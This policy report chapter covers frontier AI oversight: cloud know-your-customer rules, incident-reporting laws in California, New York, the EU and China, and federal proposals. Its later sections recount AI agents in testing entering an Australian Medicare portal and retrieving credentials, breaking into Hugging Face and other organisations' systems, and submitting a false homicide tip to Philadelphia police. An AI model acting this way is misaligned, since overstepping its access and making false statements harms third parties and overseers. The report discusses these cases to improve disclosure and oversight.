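The US government has been trying to write rules for the identity checks for almost six years. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The concern then was foreign hackers renting American servers, not AI.

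AI came into the discussion in 2023. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), testified to the Senate that September and asked Congress to require AI developers to know their customers, their cloud and their content. In October, Biden's order told cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a very large model.

The Commerce Department combined the two orders in a draft rule of 29 January 2024. According to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, providers would have had to set up a customer identification program for foreign customers. They would also have had to report any transaction they knew of that "results or could result in the training of a large AI model" with possible uses in malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that wilful blindness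 would have counted as knowledge.

The draft was both too broad and too narrow for what Heim and colleagues wanted. It required identity checks on every foreign customer, including someone renting a single server for a small website, but it didn't cover American developers, whose models can be just as dangerous. Heim and colleagues would check only customers who rent at frontier scale, whether American or foreign. Including Americans would probably take an act of Congress, because the emergency powers behind the draft apply to dealings with foreigners.

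Industry groups disliked how broad the proposals were. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that it had "grave concerns" about the effects on companies, users' privacy and even national security. *Comments to the Department of Commerce* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but argued that flaws in the proposals would make them ineffective. Hackers might pass the identity check by using stolen identities, and millions of honest customers would have to hand over documents.

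A March 2025 copy of AGORA still listed the rule as unfinished, and there is no sign that the department has finished it since. Trump had by that March rescinded one of the two orders the rule was based on.

Export controls have come closest to filling the gap. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt mainly with the export of chips and model weights, but it also gave cloud providers a new "red flag", a warning sign that a company should investigate before going ahead with a deal. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the flag applied when a provider helped train an export-controlled model for a company that was headquartered, or had a parent company headquartered, in certain countries.

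The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule, and the law firm Pillsbury advised that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The department had sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March without a public explanation (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). The red flag for cloud providers was therefore still law, but the department was not enforcing it.

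The United States requires data centres in China that buy certain American chips to screen their customers. In January 2026 it began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and similar products there case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), the buyer must run rigorous know-your-customer checks and limit the cloud services it sells, including AI training, so that unauthorised customers can't use the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places. American cloud providers must avoid customers under sanctions, but no final rule requires them to check for AI training.

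In June 2026, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. Gottheimer complained that China could dodge export controls by "renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). But the bill would only allow providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, and would not require them to look for it or report it.

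### Microsoft asks for the duty

On 8 December 2026 Microsoft's Brad Smith asked the government for a law requiring large American cloud providers to screen customers who develop AI and to report questionable behaviour (The News International, *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers*, 2026). The request is one of five parts of a plan that also includes legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and government evaluation of frontier models (Giella, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, 2026).

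Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further than the 2024 draft. Companies would identify anyone who obtains frontier-scale computing power and find out who ultimately controls it. They would then monitor the account for signs that an intruder had taken it over or that the customer was evading the rules. Companies would do the same for anyone with elevated access to high-risk capabilities, such as a security firm that uses a model with some of its safeguards removed. Several companies along the chain would therefore run checks, each with different information.

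The hospital emergency shows why the extra checks matter. At hour 0, the cloud provider saw a dozen small accounts with shared payment details. Heim and colleagues' scheme would have missed them because they rented too few chips to trigger a frontier-scale check. The 2024 draft might have caught them if the criminals were foreign and couldn't produce convincing documents. Under the broader duty, the developer might have stopped them when they asked for elevated access. But if an ordinary account was enough for the attack, neither company would have had a reason to check.

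A duty to screen customers would not settle whom the provider should alert. Heim and colleagues say governments would have to create formal channels between providers and regulators, among other things. Providers could also use such a channel to send the kind of warning that nobody was required to send at hour 0, even about a customer far too small for a frontier check.

### Privacy and the limits of the provider's view

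Customers have reason to fear that cloud providers will pass the government more than safety warnings. American providers already receive secret demands for data. In 2022, the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Europe's highest court has twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. A foreign developer might reasonably suspect that a report about its training job would end up with an American rival or spy agency.

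Heim and colleagues answer that their scheme concerns a few large companies, and that privacy law mostly protects individuals. They also suggest that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For customers in allied countries, the provider could report to the customer's own government, which would share some of what it learned with the US government. These limits address most of the privacy objection to frontier-scale checks. They are harder to keep if the same system is also used to catch small-scale criminals, because someone then has to examine ordinary customers.

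Some developers, the largest being Google and Meta, own their data centres, so no outside provider can check on them. Heim and colleagues would have the law treat a company's internal use of chips like a sale, so that Google's cloud business would have to keep records on Google's AI researchers. But employees reporting on their colleagues would not be independent, so regulators would also need inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

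Belfield describes a more technical check, in which an auditor would send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a large data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. This method is easier for a company to accept than a search of its files, because the auditor would learn only whether a chip was in use, not what it was computing.

Oversight can still work when training is spread over many sites. If one provider owns the sites, its billing and network records show the whole job. If several providers own them, the pooled totals from the earlier example would be enough. The more serious threat is progress that reduces the need for large data centres. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or better ways of training on scattered chips, would make his proposals much less attractive.

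Falling costs already have a similar effect. In his proposal for private certifiers, Dean Ball estimated that each ability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If training costs fall that fast and a model takes 6.2 × 10^25 operations to train this year, an equally capable model will take 6.2 × 10^24 next year. A single provider could then host the whole run, and it would still be below the European threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but they would soon be checking thousands of customers instead of a dozen. Oversight through the cloud therefore works best for spotting the first few companies to reach a dangerous ability, and gets steadily less effective for those that follow.

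A model can also become more capable after training, for example if a user lets it work on a problem for longer, has it make a thousand attempts and keeps the best, or connects it to better tools. None of this changes the count of training operations. Providers would still see the chips that such use requires, and Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could set thresholds for the scale of deployment too. But a provider couldn't distinguish a thousand attempts at one break-in from a thousand users asking one question each, because both would produce much the same load. The developer, or whoever else runs the model, would have to detect the difference.

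Customers who dislike American checks can rent from foreign providers instead. If that happens often, the United States loses both the business and the information. Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Only countries that applied the new body's standards would get access to the best chips. The H200 rule applies the same idea on a smaller scale, by requiring a Chinese data centre to accept the checks before it can get the chips. But American officials would find it hard to confirm that a company in China was screening its customers honestly. The arrangement also lasts only as long as buyers can't get comparable chips from someone else.

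Open-weight models weaken the case further. Smith argues that know-your-customer checks would add a layer of protection for these models, according to The News International. He is right about large operations, because a group that wanted to run thousands of copies of a powerful open-weight model would probably have to rent the chips, and its provider would at least know who it was. But a person who wants to remove a model's safeguards, or ask it about one pathogen, may need only a few machines.

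### Reporting on one's own partners

The cloud providers acting as intermediaries would have conflicts of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to the leading developers, own shares in them and build rival models. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024. Google has also invested in Anthropic and competes with it through Gemini.

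In most cases these ties give a provider a reason not to report. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, the 90-day run in the earlier example would bring in about $86 million. If a report meant losing the contract, and regulators discovered one concealed run in ten, the fine would have to exceed $860 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the lost revenue. Owning shares in the developer strengthens the incentive. If a report delayed a model and reduced OpenAI's value by $1 billion, a 27% owner would lose $270 million on paper.

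Competition can push the other way. A provider losing customers to a developer's model might be eager to report that developer, or might interpret an ambiguous record against it. A developer that feared this would have a reason to tell its provider as little as possible. The two motives won't reliably cancel out, and a regulator would have trouble knowing which one had influenced a provider's decision to report or not.

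Microsoft's request for compulsory checks shows that a provider may support a duty that would burden it, though it could also benefit. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, thinks the plan looks like an attempt to make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. A screening department, like an audit, would cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. Heim and colleagues also worry that new rules could concentrate the market further, and want the technical tools for verification to be available to small providers. Ferreira (2026), in *Microsoft says AI is 'veering off course' and 'will not save itself'*, is more sympathetic, arguing that nobody has yet come up with a good alternative. Critics and supporters could test Microsoft's sincerity by watching whether it screens its own customers this way before a law requires it.

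Providers also have a commercial interest in the customers they would screen. As The News International points out, open-weight models create demand for computing power beyond a few major developers. A provider that checked those customers strictly would slow the growth of a promising part of its business, and might lose them to a competitor with looser checks. This is a good argument for a legal duty on every provider, since a provider with strict checks would then be less likely to lose business because of them.

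Heim and colleagues proposed several safeguards against collusion. Providers might need a licence, which they could lose for false reporting. Regulators could make random checks, whistleblowers could report what their employers hid, and competition law could limit the closest partnerships. The US Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into those partnerships in January 2024.

They also suggest a register of advanced chips, in which sellers would record every sale and transfer. Regulators could compare it with the providers' reports. If a provider had 100,000 registered chips but accounted for the use of only 80,000, it would have to explain the other 20,000, which were enough for a frontier training run in the earlier example.

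## The case for binding legal duties

Registers and licences for cloud providers would need a law behind them, and many campaigners want the law to set safety standards for developers as well. In September 2026, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards written by the government and compulsory independent audits. The groups accept that companies' recent promises of openness are progress, but write that such promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

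The economic argument for binding duties is that most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outsiders, such as hospital patients or bank customers, who have no say in how carefully a developer works. Suppose that $30 million of extra security would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. That reduction is worth $100 million a year to society. But if the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the reduction is worth $10 million a year to the company, which is less than the $30 million cost. A conscientious manager might pay for the security anyway, but a rival could gain an advantage by spending the same money on chips.

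A voluntary scheme is also weaker if even one firm stays out, because attackers can move to that firm's model. A law can bind that firm too, and it can reassure the firms that are willing to take part. In the earlier example, reports were useful only if all three firms sent them, and each firm withheld its report because it feared the others would do the same. The firms would have less reason for that fear if they all knew the law required them to report.

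Laws also have gaps. A developer that does no business in the United States can ignore an American statute, and regulators cannot fine an open-weight model itself. The argument for binding duties is that they would cover the handful of companies at the frontier, where new dangers tend to appear first.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's wording more closely. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and its Code of Practice sets the deadline in days. The Code is voluntary, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer that doesn't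 sign must prove some other way that it meets the Act's binding duties.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Nearly the same as in California | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious harm to property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights |
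| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; longer for other harms |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
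| Cloud providers | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have these duties only as developers of their own models. None of the three laws would make a cloud provider report a suspicious customer.

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the deadlines. Under California's SB 53, harm from misuse counts only if it exceeds 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The hospital emergency described earlier might never reach that threshold, in which case the developer would not have to report it and neither Californian deadline would start. The European definition is broader, since one death is enough.

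Even where a duty applies, the report may come too late to help. In the hospital emergency, the developer learned at hour 40 that its former users had carried out the attack. If the deadlines ran from then, California's 24 hours would end at hour 64, the EU's two days at hour 88 and New York's 72 hours at hour 112. Only California's would expire before the software maker issued its fix at hour 72. These deadlines suit regulators who want to learn from an incident afterwards. To protect the next hospital, a law would need a separate duty to immediately warn anyone in danger.

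For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. If regulators discovered one in ten concealed incidents, the expected fine for concealing an incident would be at most $60 million in Europe and $100,000 in California. The California figure is less than some companies would spend on lawyers to write the report. California can fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine if they don't.

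Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law in mid-2026. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement are nearly identical, except that Illinois also makes large developers hire an independent auditor. Illinois also added a requirement that large developers run an anonymous internal channel for worried employees, update those employees monthly on what the company is doing, and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). At OpenAI, managers reportedly ignored staff who raised security concerns. Such a channel would at least have brought those concerns to the board.

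### What the recipient must do with a report

Someone still has to act on a report once it arrives. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53's reporting system is meant to ensure that severe events "are tracked and addressed in a timely manner", but the law is much more specific about tracking them than about addressing them. The bill text, reproduced by the law firm Sidley, requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report incidents, and a confidential way for large developers to send summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the reports about internal use, according to the section of the code on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

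The office must review developers' reports and may pass them to other state agencies or the federal government. It doesn't have to warn a hospital, contact the developer's rivals or send anyone to help. From 1 January 2027, Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code also requires the office to report every year to the legislature on the incidents it has reviewed. These reports should help lawmakers improve the law, but lawmakers may not hear about a danger the office reviews in February until the following January.

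The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. But the AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission's AI Office to do any of this after it receives a report. A company that reports on the second day has met its obligation even if nobody reads the report for a month.

### China's emergency plan

China instead added AI to the disaster-management system it had been building since the early 2000s. Its February 2025 emergency plan lists AI security beside earthquakes and epidemics, and calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" in every area listed. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

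The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

Officials have used this sequence for natural disasters, serious accidents and public health emergencies. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply it to generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. Agreed severity levels could spare officials debates like those that took up time in the European exercises.

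However, Zhang and colleagues find that the measures for preventing an AI catastrophe are underdeveloped. The main binding rules date from 2023 and require companies to register public-facing models that could influence public opinion and to pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers matters such as core socialist values, discrimination and reliability. A model could presumably do well on all of these and still be good at designing pathogens. TC260's safety framework covers such dangers, but it is not binding.

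Zhang's team want regulators to require tests for catastrophic capabilities. Each frontier developer would also have to maintain a safety policy that sets out in advance which precautions each test result triggers. These duties would fill in the first two phases, where most of the useful work against biological weapons and stolen model weights has to happen. The team see the EU and American states moving towards similar policies. If China adopted these rules, it would have both the tests and an organised response, whereas California has assigned nobody to the response. It is unknown whether the Chinese system would work against a runaway model, because its record comes from floods and epidemics.

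### OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, is the most detailed proposal for an American equivalent, and OpenAI is one of the companies it would regulate. Congress would adopt the requirements shared by the three states' laws and then override those laws. Developers would have to test for severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, secure their unreleased weights, pay for an annual independent audit and report critical safety incidents. CAISI, the federal centre that now tests models by agreement, would become permanent.

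Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine the model and its safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would then publish the findings and its response, and decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

On 18 June the Institute for Security and Technology published a commentary on the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In it, Khan (2026) argues that "mandatory" here comes close to "advisory", because CAISI can't withhold permission. She considers disclosure and later liability workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, which a lawsuit can't undo. The deadline makes matters worse. If CAISI can finish two evaluations a month and five developers submit models at once,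 a one-month limit would allow three models to be released untested. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

She also worries that Congress could override the states' laws in a day, while CAISI needs years to develop its tests. In between, California's working law would be gone and its replacement would not yet function. A clause that kept each state law in force until CAISI was ready would solve this, but until then developers would not have the single national rulebook they want.

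OpenAI's blueprint asks companies to report incidents "involving deployed models", but the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's systems were in internal training and tests. A law with that wording might not have required OpenAI to report the episode. The blueprint also proposes periodic outside assessments that would cover internal use, but a yearly assessment is a poor substitute for an immediate report.

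Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic published a rival one modelled on aviation safety. According to Khan, it would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. So two leading developers agree that testing should be compulsory but disagree about whether failing a test should have any direct effect.

### What Congress has done

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of their Great American AI Act in the same week that OpenAI released its blueprint. The draft includes incident reporting and would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Senator Mark Warner proposed compulsory government testing before release but only voluntary incident reporting, according to Axios' *Inside Sen.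 Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). This combination is odd because testing before release can't show what happens afterwards.

By mid-September, Senate negotiators from both parties were working on a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The campaigners who wrote to the Senate two days later opposed overriding state laws. They want federal law to be a minimum that states can add to.

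The talks had stalled by 29 September, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bill before the November elections. That day, Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make reviews mandatory. Republican Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). One objection is enough to block such a request, so the episode doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

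Warner promised to keep trying. In October a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December.

State laws therefore remain the main binding rules on catastrophic AI risk in the United States. The federal government has actively opposed them, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, and President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. But Zhang and colleagues note that overriding these laws generally takes an act of Congress. KPMG (2026) suggests that if more states adopt the same requirements, the result could amount to a national standard without federal legislation.

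### Objections to binding duties

Critics doubt that government has enough qualified staff to enforce such laws. Khan reads the Obernolte–Trahan draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she expects a shortage of experts rather than computers, because AI companies pay far more. Many qualified people have worked at the companies they would be judging, so the agency would also need rules on conflicts of interest. Supporters can reply that there are only roughly five frontier developers. Khan argues that the government could therefore do the assessments itself instead of building an industry of private assessors paid by the developers. Receiving incident reports also takes fewer specialists than testing models, so an understaffed government could start with the reports.

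Another complaint is that legal thresholds go out of date. This concern contributed to the governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts critics' fear that the bill's computing threshold would come to cover routine development while missing smaller, more efficient models with dangerous abilities. An agency could update the threshold, but Khan notes that changes to binding rules require public consultation and a reasoned justification, which take time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours compulsory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A law can require a developer to publish its own safety limits and keep to them, and the developer can then revise the limits for each model. But because the developer chooses the limits, an auditor who checks whether it followed its own plan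 may not assess whether the plan was adequate.

Compliance costs are also a fair concern. Khan compares the audit and evaluation to a toll on start-ups just as they enter the frontier. Lawmakers can exempt companies with low revenue, as the states do for their heavier duties, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company with 40 employees and hardly any sales could train a model that helps people make pathogens. It would be better to base the duty on what the model can do and have the government pay for the evaluation. A fee on the five largest developers could fund this, at little cost to them, and newcomers would avoid most of the compliance costs.

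The hardest objection to answer is that legal duties may make companies disclose less. Once a report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, lawyers will read the definition of an incident narrowly, and engineers may avoid writing down suspicions that could later count as knowledge. The definitions are loose enough to allow this. Khan points to the 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of what companies must report.

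Lawmakers can reduce this effect without removing it. The European Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and California restricts who can read the most sensitive reports. Whistleblower protections make concealment riskier, because a company that hides an incident has to trust everyone who knows about it to stay silent. A law could also require reports only when harm or an escape has actually occurred, which would fit the Frontier Model Forum's wish to keep near misses in a separate, voluntary channel.

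California's annual reports will offer some evidence, though it will be hard to interpret. If the first one lists only two incidents, that could mean that developers had few incidents or that they found legal grounds not to report others. The state could get a better idea by checking how many of the incidents reported by employees and members of the public the developers had also reported.

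## Whether companies and governments will share warnings in time

California's first annual report isn't due until 2027, but two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how long warnings can take. In each, a developer's model acted improperly on a public body's website, nobody at the developer noticed at the time, and the developer did not contact the public body until almost three months later.

### The Medicare breach

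In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had trouble finding the figure, so it got into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics service belonging to the agency Services Australia. It then searched system information and source code for the answer. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records. Its review also found activity on the websites of three other Australian public bodies.

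The timeline below relies mostly on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament, as summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The contact with the Signals Directorate and the entry for 22 September come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reports by the Guardian. Dates are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June rather than 18 June.

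| Date | Days since breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal. |
| By 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after searching back through billions of training and test runs. |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | 84 | Staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
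| 15 September | 88 | Staff confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency. |
| About 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it. |
| 22 September | 95 | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time. |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the government took the last nine to pass the report on.

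OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident in July had prompted it to review earlier runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). If so, the first 54 days of the delay would shrink to hours.

OpenAI chose to hold off for the next 29 days because it wanted to give the government a full account, and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The account was still inaccurate after the wait. The email of 10 September said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the statement that Gibson quotes lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A three-line warning in August would have been more useful, even though it would have been less complete.

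OpenAI also had better contacts than a public inbox. Bot Mutiny reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman didn't mention the breach. OpenAI decided that the activity involving one of the other three public bodies didn't meet its own criterion for disclosure, because the access seemed consistent with what the public could see. No outsider had the chance to assess that decision, though one might have agreed with it.

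OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the breach and the company's response. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). In early October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

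The government's nine days had a different cause. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and staff handled it as one, first checking that the flaw was real. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's own department (PM&C), finds that the government's procedures work well for malicious attacks but can't identify a novel incident of this kind. Because nobody was sure how novel the incident was, staff didn't consider its wider implications early. A company can therefore report promptly and still fail to warn the people who need to know. This weakens the case for making government the hub, at least until governments have a staffed contact point for such reports.

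The review calls OpenAI's timing and method of disclosure "inadequate" and recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also calls for closer cooperation, including staff exchanges with AI companies, and for encouraging those companies to do research in Australia in the hope of gaining leverage. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the government backed all 18 recommendations. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government will go further by creating an AI safety regulator and requiring companies to report hacks.

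Such a duty, with a deadline of 72 hours after discovery, would have cut OpenAI's delay after discovery from 29 days to 3, and the prime minister's office would have heard on day 66 instead of day 92. This strengthens the case for binding duties. But a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the first 54 days, which were more than half of the total delay.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

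On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a web page that the Philadelphia police use to collect information about unsolved murders. The model was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable and put it at two months, although 81 days had passed.

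The tip had been marked as spam. The police had no obvious way to know that an AI model had written it, so only Anthropic could have raised the alarm. Anthropic published its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), two days after it told the police. It says it briefed the White House and notified each government agency affected.

The delay likely occurred because Anthropic spent the summer looking for a different kind of incident. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company had searched for break-ins during tests of hacking skill, but the false statement typed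 into a public form was not a break-in and was not made during such a test.

That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent, partly for speed. It missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious, but a false tip could easily count as less serious than a break-in.

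These searches give some support to every position except the one based on cloud providers. Anthropic started its review within two days of its rival OpenAI's disclosure, as supporters of industry coordination would hope, though OpenAI had disclosed the incident publicly rather than through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic found the fourth break-in only after it had to prepare records for an outside evaluator, which favours outside scrutiny. The White House got its briefing without a subpoena. A cloud provider would probably have noticed nothing in any of these cases, since a model that fills in a web form or queries a statistics page produces very little traffic compared with the training job around it.

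Disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI show why a company should report before it has finished investigating. Anthropic quickly published an incomplete disclosure in July and filled the gap six weeks later. OpenAI was slow to notify Australia, and its notice was still wrong about the credentials.

### A reporting system for dangerous capabilities

These warnings concerned things that models had already done. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving warnings earlier, when somebody discovers what a model can do. It adapts a practice from cybersecurity, in which a researcher who finds a flaw in software tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it.

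The proposed scheme has three roles. Finders, such as developers and independent researchers, discover the capability. A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, receives the reports and passes on the noteworthy ones. Defenders, mainly government agencies and companies, investigate and respond. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public.

In a hypothetical case, a developer finds 60 days before a model's planned release that the model can break into the controllers that run many cities' water pumps.

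1. The developer sends the coordinator its test results and the planned release date.
2. The coordinator compares the report with others, decides that it is urgent and passes it to the agency that leads the working group on infrastructure.
3. That agency tests the model itself and finds out which utilities use the controllers.
4. The developer lets the controllers' makers use the model to find the flaws, and they write patches.
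5. Rival developers check whether their own models can do the same. The cloud provider that stores the weights tightens its security, because the model has become more attractive to thieves.
6. The developer releases the model.

Suppose the utilities need 80 days to patch their pumps. If they learn of the danger only at the release, the pumps are vulnerable for 80 days. If the report reaches them on day 5, they finish on day 85, and the pumps are vulnerable for 25 days after the release. The developer could give them time to finish by delaying the release another 25 days, but the scheme only covers sharing information, so the developer would still decide whether to wait.

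O'Brien and colleagues list cloud providers among the defenders, who could provide extra security, keep records, verify compliance and help to enforce rules. Most proposals treat providers as informants. A provider that knew what a stolen model could do could better judge which alarms to take seriously. This partly answers the complaint that providers cannot see what matters about a model.

The design depends on somebody recognising the capability. O'Brien and colleagues set that problem aside and assume that tests will improve. Many of the experts they interviewed also complained that definitions of a dangerous capability are too vague. This could lead companies that fear penalties to report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, as has happened with the US system for reports of child sexual abuse material. It could also lead companies to withhold a report when they are unsure whether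 the legal protection covers it.

A report that a model hides its intentions from its testers would also have no obvious recipient, unlike a report about water pumps. O'Brien and colleagues found that no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as models that act autonomously or deceive people. The scheme would therefore probably work best against cyberattacks and worst against loss of control.

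They wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the reporting requirements, which combines the view that government should lead with the view that duties should be binding. Biden's executive order, since rescinded, already required some reporting when they wrote, but they thought that system had trouble getting the information to those who could use it. Gold Eagle resembles their coordinator but handles software flaws rather than model capabilities.

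### Giving developers the government's intelligence

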